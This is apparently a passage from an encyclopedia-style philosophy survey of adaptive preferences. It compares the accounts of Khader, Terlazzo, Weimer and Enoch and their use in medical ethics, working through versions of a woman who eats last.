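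Khader judges an intervention by whether people flourish more as a result. She criticises microcredit schemes, which lend small sums to poor women, for treating income or wider choice as empowerment in itself, when a woman who earns more may also face more violence at home. Cudd replies that this standard makes a woman's welfare depend on how violent men react, and that the answer is to raise her income and reduce the violence.

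### Paternalism and imperialism

Khader considers the objections that such interventions are paternalistic, coercive or disrespectful, and that they violate the harm principle, which allows interference only to prevent harm to others. She replies to all of them that the people concerned help set both the aims and the means. For example, an agency does not override a woman's judgment if it asks her what is keeping her from eating and acts on her answer.

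Khader answers the charge of cultural imperialism by arguing that her idea of flourishing is too minimal to belong to any one culture, and that people can find common ground through respectful discussion. Lemay, who broadly supports her approach, is not convinced that a cross-cultural idea of the good exists. Lemay observes that Khader escapes the criticisms of Nussbaum's list partly by not supplying a list, which also weakens the force of Khader's idea of flourishing. Still, Nussbaum wanted countries to write her list into their constitutions, whereas Khader wants only a guide for particular interventions, so a mistake in Khader's idea would do less damage.

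The strength of these replies depends on the quality of the discussion. Villagers who hope the agency will build them a well have a reason to tell it what it wants to hear. Terlazzo raises a different objection, that perfectionism is itself disrespectful, however politely an agency applies it.

Khader admits that her answer to the charge of paternalism assumes that people want to flourish, and that people who do not are difficult cases for her theory. If the woman in version B talks everything through and still wants less than she needs, the agency can no longer say it is helping her get what she wants. Cudd suggests looking at the effect on others, since a woman who upholds an oppressive custom makes it harder for other women to refuse it. That would justify intervening without paternalism, but it would apply equally to the woman in version C if her fasting put pressure on her neighbours.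 It also gives no reason to help someone whose self-denial affects only herself.

Discussion can also do harm. Laura Engel (2020), in *The Importance of Disambiguating Adaptive States in Development Theory and Practice*, supports Khader's general approach but wants to replace the word "preferences" with "beliefs", "choices", "desires" and "values". Values give people a sense of meaning and identity, so trying to change those values can cause inner conflict and distress and leave people less able to act. Some values are sacred, meaning that a community treats them as infinitely important and beyond comparison. Even deliberating about such a value violates it, much as parents would be offended by a polite discussion of what price they would take for their child.

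Engel's distinctions matter for the woman who eats last. An agency can tell her that she is anaemic, or protect her from her husband, without challenging her values. But if she eats last because she believes that God asks it of her, inviting her to weigh this against her iron levels may hurt her, even if she is free to decline. Engel does not rule out intervening in such cases, but she wants agencies to consider this harm when they decide whether and how to intervene. This is a reason to try changing conditions first.

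### Dorsey and the bullfighter

Dorsey holds that adaptation itself must help to explain what is wrong with adaptive preferences, and he thinks Khader's account fails this test. In *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, he objects to the habit of revising theories of morality, well-being and justice to accommodate adaptive preferences. Applied to Khader, his objection is that the conflict with flourishing fully explains what is wrong with these preferences, since hunger is as harmful in version C as in version B.

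Khader's bullfighter is meant to show otherwise. He risks being gored or killed, so his preference conflicts with basic flourishing. Yet if he chose bullfighting from a decent range of options, his preference is not inappropriately adaptive and does not call for the kind of intervention Khader has in mind. If the conflict with flourishing were all that mattered, he would be in the same position as the woman in version B. The conditions under which each formed the preference must therefore also matter.

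The example shows that conditions affect what institutions should do. They less clearly affect how bad the preference is, which is Dorsey's question. His defender can say that being gored is equally bad for a bullfighter from a rich family and for one who had no other way to earn a living. We hesitate to interfere with the rich one because he knew he could have done something else and chose bullfighting. But that is very close to saying that his choice was autonomous, and Khader has declined to define adaptive preferences in terms of autonomy.

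## Terlazzo's account: autonomy, valuable alternatives and respect

Terlazzo defines adaptive preferences in terms of autonomy. Like Khader, she wants to criticise unjust conditions without insulting the people who live in them, but she thinks any definition based on a view of what is good for people will insult some of them. Her argument depends on distinguishing two kinds of respect.

### Two kinds of respect

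The philosopher Stephen Darwall distinguished recognition respect, the consideration owed to every person as a moral agent, from appraisal respect, a good opinion of someone, which nobody can demand. Terlazzo divides recognition respect into primary recognition respect, which rules out forcing people to live against their convictions, and secondary recognition respect. The secondary kind rules out publicly denying the worth of people's conception of the good, because they have an interest in being seen as authorities on their own lives.

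A neighbour who thinks a woman is wasting her life by fasting violates neither kind of respect, since he only withholds his good opinion. Terlazzo holds states to a stricter standard because they have no freedom of conscience and have obligations to all their citizens. She doesn't object to laws like the one giving each American state two senators, which some citizens dislike but which lets people who disagree share a government. The Declaration of Independence, by contrast, presents human equality as a self-evident truth, and so divides citizens into those with true moral beliefs and those with false ones. Few people would want to withdraw that claim, and Terlazzo leaves open whether other obligations can outweigh secondary respect. But she thinks a state should avoid such claims when it can, because people whose government calls their values false will find it harder to believe that their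 lives are worth pursuing.

### The argument against Nussbaum

Nussbaum's list is compatible with primary respect because nobody has to use the capabilities on it. A religious believer with plenty of food, for example, may still fast. But in her early work she presented the items on the list as what makes a life human. A state that adopts the list on those grounds implies that anyone who rejects an item has misunderstood their own humanity.

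In the late 1990s Nussbaum tried to avoid this problem by following John Rawls and offering her list as a basis for political agreement among people with different views of life. Terlazzo argues that the problem returns through Nussbaum's idea of internal capability, the part of a capability that lies within the person. A child surrounded by books cannot choose whether to read them until she has learned to read. Terlazzo thinks that many items on the list also require certain values. Someone brought up to think only of his own interests isn't really able to care for others, however many people he meets. If so, people must see value in a capability to count as having it, and those who don't will seem to lack it.

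Terlazzo objects that this view can make a person's authority over her own good depend on what she prefers. Suppose two women believe, after equally careful thought, that women should not go to school. One attended school, and the other was kept out as a girl but has since had every chance to study. On this view, the first may count as an authority on her own good, but the second cannot unless she changes her mind. The second woman therefore gets less respect because she was treated unjustly as a girl.

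One step in this argument is doubtful, because being able to see the value of something is different from valuing it. A person who once loved reading but gave it up as vanity can still read. Terlazzo acknowledges that Nussbaum never states the definition attributed to her, but Terlazzo also has more direct evidence. Nussbaum writes that a habituated preference not to have an item on the list "will not count in the social choice function", although an equally habituated preference to have it will. Nussbaum therefore treats two preferences with the same kind of history differently because of their content.

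Terlazzo extends the criticism to Khader, whose definition openly relies on flourishing, but only part of it applies. Khader avoids the charge of holding preferences hostage because her definition excludes preferences that someone would keep under good conditions. The bullfighter can still complain that public institutions consider his way of life incompatible with flourishing. If he thinks courage in the ring is the best thing a life can contain, those institutions deny him secondary respect even if they don't interfere with him. Khader could answer that her idea of flourishing comes from discussion across cultures, but someone who rejects the outcome of that discussion has the same complaint.

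### Judging the alternatives

*Conceptualizing Adaptive Preferences Respectfully* (Terlazzo 2016) offers an account meant to show both kinds of respect. On this account, a preference is autonomous, and so not adaptive, if it has survived reflection in light of alternatives that were live and valuable. An alternative is live if the person can seriously imagine taking it up. Terlazzo calls the account indirectly substantive because it requires the alternatives a person had to be valuable, but not what the person ends up preferring.

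Whether an alternative is valuable is separate from whether it is live. A good local school is valuable but not live for a girl who cannot picture herself there, and a woman who has to choose between two violent suitors has live alternatives that are not valuable.

In her thesis, *Adaptive preferences and children's options*, Terlazzo accepts that people may legitimately prefer options that others find unattractive or marginalising. But she thinks such preferences deserve full deference only if people chose from among valuable alternatives. She had already suggested in 2014 that capability lists like Nussbaum's could help identify what stops people from developing thoughtful preferences. A government could then build schools because education helps people work out what they want, without declaring that a life without education is worse.

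Somebody still has to judge which alternatives are valuable, but this is usually less insulting than judging a person's preferences. Telling a nun that marriage is worthwhile does not deny the worth of life in a convent. The criticism is also of her circumstances, so she can address it without changing her mind.

Terlazzo's account reduces the disrespect, but some of it remains in the judgment about which alternatives are valuable. If a woman believes it is a sin to eat before her husband, an official who counts equal meals as a valuable alternative contradicts her. If a community offers its daughters three religious callings and the official thinks none of them has any value, he would have to treat every daughter's choice as non-autonomous, however carefully she had made it, and would deny the worth of the community's whole way of life. Terlazzo could set a lower standard for what counts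 as valuable, but then she could criticise fewer oppressive situations.

### A fourth version of the meal

The woman in version C passes easily, since she ate equal meals for years and could do so again. The woman in version B, who believes she deserves less, probably can't seriously imagine accepting a larger portion, so equal meals are available to her but not live. Her preference is adaptive on Terlazzo's account. If she came to see equal meals as a real possibility, thought about them and still ate last, the same preference would become autonomous.

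Version A is awkward for Terlazzo's account. The woman's only alternative to hunger is a beating, so the account, read literally, implies that her preference for hunger is not autonomous, even though she has thought clearly about it. This conclusion may be a fair criticism of her household, but she still knows better than any official how to stay safe.

A further version separates Terlazzo from Khader:

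- **Version D.** She has never had equal meals and has never thought of them as something she could have. If she had grown up with them, she would still have come to eat last and to eat little.

On Khader's definition, this preference is not inappropriately adaptive, because better conditions would not change it. Terlazzo has to call it adaptive because she requires actual exposure to alternatives. It would probably not count as adaptive under her own 2014 sketch, which described adaptive preferences as ones people would be unlikely to want if they reflected on them in better circumstances.

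Terlazzo's later view seems closer to the ordinary meaning of self-government. If parents pick a husband for their daughter and he happens to be the man she would have picked, she is lucky, but she has not chosen him. Khader's verdict is a more plausible guide to whether the woman needs an institution to question her preference, because she would want the same thing under better conditions.

In practice, though, nobody knows what the woman in version D would do. An official applying Khader's test has to guess, whereas Terlazzo's account suggests making equal meals a real possibility and seeing what she chooses. If she considers them and keeps her practice, her preference is no longer adaptive.

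### Adults and children

Alternatives are easier to offer to people who have not yet formed a preference. In *Children, Adults, and Adaptive Preferences*, Terlazzo complains that even the best work on adaptive preferences considers only adults. She describes Elisa, a poor woman who eats only after her husband has had his fill and often goes hungry herself. Elisa might think self-sacrifice is the highest good, or she might want her husband to eat well because his heavy labour supports the family. Terlazzo thinks institutions should respond to adults like Elisa by talking with them and letting their own convictions guide the discussion.

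Elisa's daughters are in a different position, because people generally accept that adults may act for a child's good without the child's agreement, and young children rarely have a considered view of the good that others could disrespect. Terlazzo concludes that policy should respect the autonomy of adults but promote that of children, so that children don't form adaptive preferences. This fits Terlazzo's argument that satisfying a preference can become good for someone even if forming it was bad for them.

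A school that serves girls and boys the same lunch would let Elisa's daughters experience equal meals without asking Elisa to eat differently, but they might come home and ask why their mother eats last. Terlazzo recognises that parents are part of a child's circumstances, so promoting a child's autonomy can conflict with respecting a parent's. She asks how to settle such conflicts and whether the state may use coercion to prevent adaptive preferences in children, but leaves both questions open. Serving the lunch seems easy to justify, but teaching the girls that their mother's sacrifice is worthless would deny Elisa secondary respect.

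### Weimer's mixed theories

In *Political efficacy, respect for agency, and adaptive preferences*, Weimer (2017) argues that Khader's and Terlazzo's accounts each lack something the other has. Both exempt preferences that people keep, or in Khader's case would keep, when they have valuable alternatives. Weimer thinks that Khader cannot justify this exemption by appealing to flourishing, because self-starvation is no healthier for someone who has other options. She could count the ability to choose among live options as part of flourishing, but choosing to starve would still not make starvation compatible with flourishing overall. He argues that autonomy justifies the exemption, because the preference is the person's own.

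Weimer raises a different objection to Terlazzo's account, that a politically useful theory must also consider whether the preference itself is compatible with flourishing. For example, a well-fed girl who enjoys school may never have been able to imagine any other life. On Terlazzo's account her preference for school is not autonomous, but no government needs to investigate it.

Weimer therefore outlines two theories that combine flourishing with autonomy. In both, a preference is open to social scrutiny only if it conflicts with basic flourishing and the person lacked suitable alternatives, but they differ about what makes an alternative suitable:

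- **Mixed Theory 1** requires an alternative that the person recognised, that was live and that was genuinely valuable.
- **Mixed Theory 2** requires only that the person recognised a live alternative, whatever anyone else thinks of its value.

Weimer prefers Mixed Theory 2. He thinks that people make a preference their own by deliberating about whether to hold it, and that this requires another option they can take seriously. Reflecting on a preference is not enough, since a brainwashed person could also reflect on what he has been made to want, or plan carefully how to act on it. But Weimer sees no reason why the other option must also meet someone else's standard of value.

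His example is a clinically depressed man who prefers not to seek help. Suppose the only alternatives the man has considered are drinking heavily and cutting himself off from his friends. On Mixed Theory 1, others may question his refusal because neither alternative is valuable. On Mixed Theory 2, they may not question it if he found those alternatives worth serious thought. Under this second theory, outsiders can judge his refusal harmful to him only if he had no live alternative at all.

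The drawback of Mixed Theory 2 is that it protects some of the preferences that critics of injustice most want to question. A society could give women several options, all of them bad, and the preference of any woman who had seriously considered more than one would be beyond criticism. Weimer accepts that this theory is less useful politically, but gives priority to respect for people's agency.

This choice is hard to accept in the depressed man's case. Depression affects which possibilities seem worth considering, so his judgment about them may be a symptom. A doctor who asks him a second time whether he wants treatment shows him little disrespect. The theory is more attractive when scrutiny could lead to officials overriding someone's decision. It also allows a clinic to offer treatment to everyone, which could give him an alternative he had not considered.

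### Injustice in a preference's history

Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, looks for the defect in how the preference came about. He imagines a woman who starves herself so that her husband can eat more than he needs, and who endorses this preference without reservation. If endorsement were enough for autonomy, the more completely an unjust society had shaped her, the more autonomous she would be. Enoch doesn't think the content of her preference is the problem either, because he would see no failure of autonomy if she did the same thing purely out of love, in a place where no gender norms encouraged it.

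Enoch argues that a preference is less autonomous when an injustice against the person who holds it shaped it in the appropriate way. The more serious the injustice, and the more it contributed to the preference, the less autonomous the preference is. Enoch admits that he cannot fully define "the appropriate way". If a kidnapper locks someone in a room with a piano and the victim comes to love playing it, the kidnapping helped to cause that love, but Enoch does not think it makes the love any less the victim's own. He also allows that people can make a preference their own by endorsing it later, perhaps once they understand the injustice behind it.

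Enoch credits Terlazzo with applying moral standards to how people come to have a preference, not to its content. Their accounts differ when people lack good options through nobody's fault. Suppose a girl learns to want very little because of a drought. Her preference is not autonomous on Terlazzo's account if she had no valuable alternative, but on Enoch's it may have no deficit, provided that she is not inwardly at odds with it. They also differ on version D. Enoch suggests that a preference may be autonomous if something besides injustice would have been enough to cause it, so the woman's preference in version D might be autonomous if her religious devotion alone would have led her to eat little.

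Enoch distinguishes non-alienation, which is living by one's own deep commitments, from sovereignty, which is having the last word about one's life. Injustice can damage non-alienation while leaving sovereignty intact. This damage weakens the case against interfering, but Enoch does not count it as a reason to interfere. Interventions often fail, and outsiders may not be able to tell whether someone has adapted or is choosing the best of several bad options. If she is choosing the best of bad options, as in version A, Enoch thinks taking that option away would only wrong her further.

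Enoch blames unjust circumstances rather than the person, but an official who applied his diagnosis would have to decide which circumstances are unjust. One of his examples is a Mormon woman who agrees to become a man's third wife. Enoch expects her community and its liberal critics to disagree about whether the community's way of raising girls is unjust. If officials side with the critics, they publicly reject a way of life that she may value, which is what Terlazzo's secondary respect is meant to prevent.

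### In the clinic

Doctors face these disputes when a patient asks for something that seems to reflect social prejudice. In *First among equals?* (*Journal of Medical Ethics*, 2022), Pennings and Symons consider whether such preferences are autonomous. They use Khader's term "inappropriately adaptive" but apply it to any preference based on social injustice that may perpetuate it. If these preferences were not autonomous, a doctor could refuse to act on them without violating the patient's autonomy. Pennings and Symons argue that nobody has found a principled way to distinguish them from ordinary autonomous preferences, let alone one that clinicians could use.

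In *Respect for autonomy in medical ethics*, a post on the journal's blog, Symons and Pennings (2022) give two examples. A woman asks for repeated cosmetic treatment because she has absorbed the idea that older women are ugly. Another patient refuses life-prolonging treatment that would leave them disabled, because of prejudice against disabled people. Symons and Pennings conclude that autonomy should never completely override the other principles of medical ethics, and that doctors should be cautious about satisfying such preferences.

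Symons and Pennings's non-medical example shows how easily the category of adaptive preferences can expand. In Jane Austen's *Pride and Prejudice*, Charlotte Lucas marries the loathsome Mr Collins because single women have little financial security. Symons and Pennings call her preference adaptive, although they define adaptive preferences as unconscious and describe her as pragmatic. She may simply be making the best of a bad situation, a possibility that Khader and Enoch both warn about.

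The lack of a clear dividing line also doesn't make every case unclear. Caution about the cosmetic request has different implications from caution about refusing treatment. A surgeon who declines to operate on a woman's face leaves her as she was, whereas treating a patient who has refused means acting on their body against their will, which violates primary recognition respect. Terlazzo's account suggests the gentler step of introducing the patient to people who live well with the disability. This could make such a life a live option, and the patient could still refuse treatment.

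Heidarifar (2026), in *Before we judge the preference*, argues that doctors should begin with how the patient came to find the preference reasonable. In Heidarifar's "subjectivity-first" approach, doctors ask how the preference came to make sense in the patient's circumstances, whether meaningful alternatives are realistically available and, if not, what would have to change. The related journal paper, *Adaptive preferences in medicine* (2026), distinguishes the norms and material conditions that make some options seem viable from how a person interprets and copes with them.

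For the patient refusing treatment, the answers might include a fear of losing work, a home with stairs, and a lifetime of hearing people describe disability as a tragedy. Hospital staff could correct that description in conversation and help with the stairs, but they could not change the job market before the patient had to decide. Heidarifar grants that the questions don't lead to a single answer, so a doctor who has asked all of them must still decide whether to accept the refusal.
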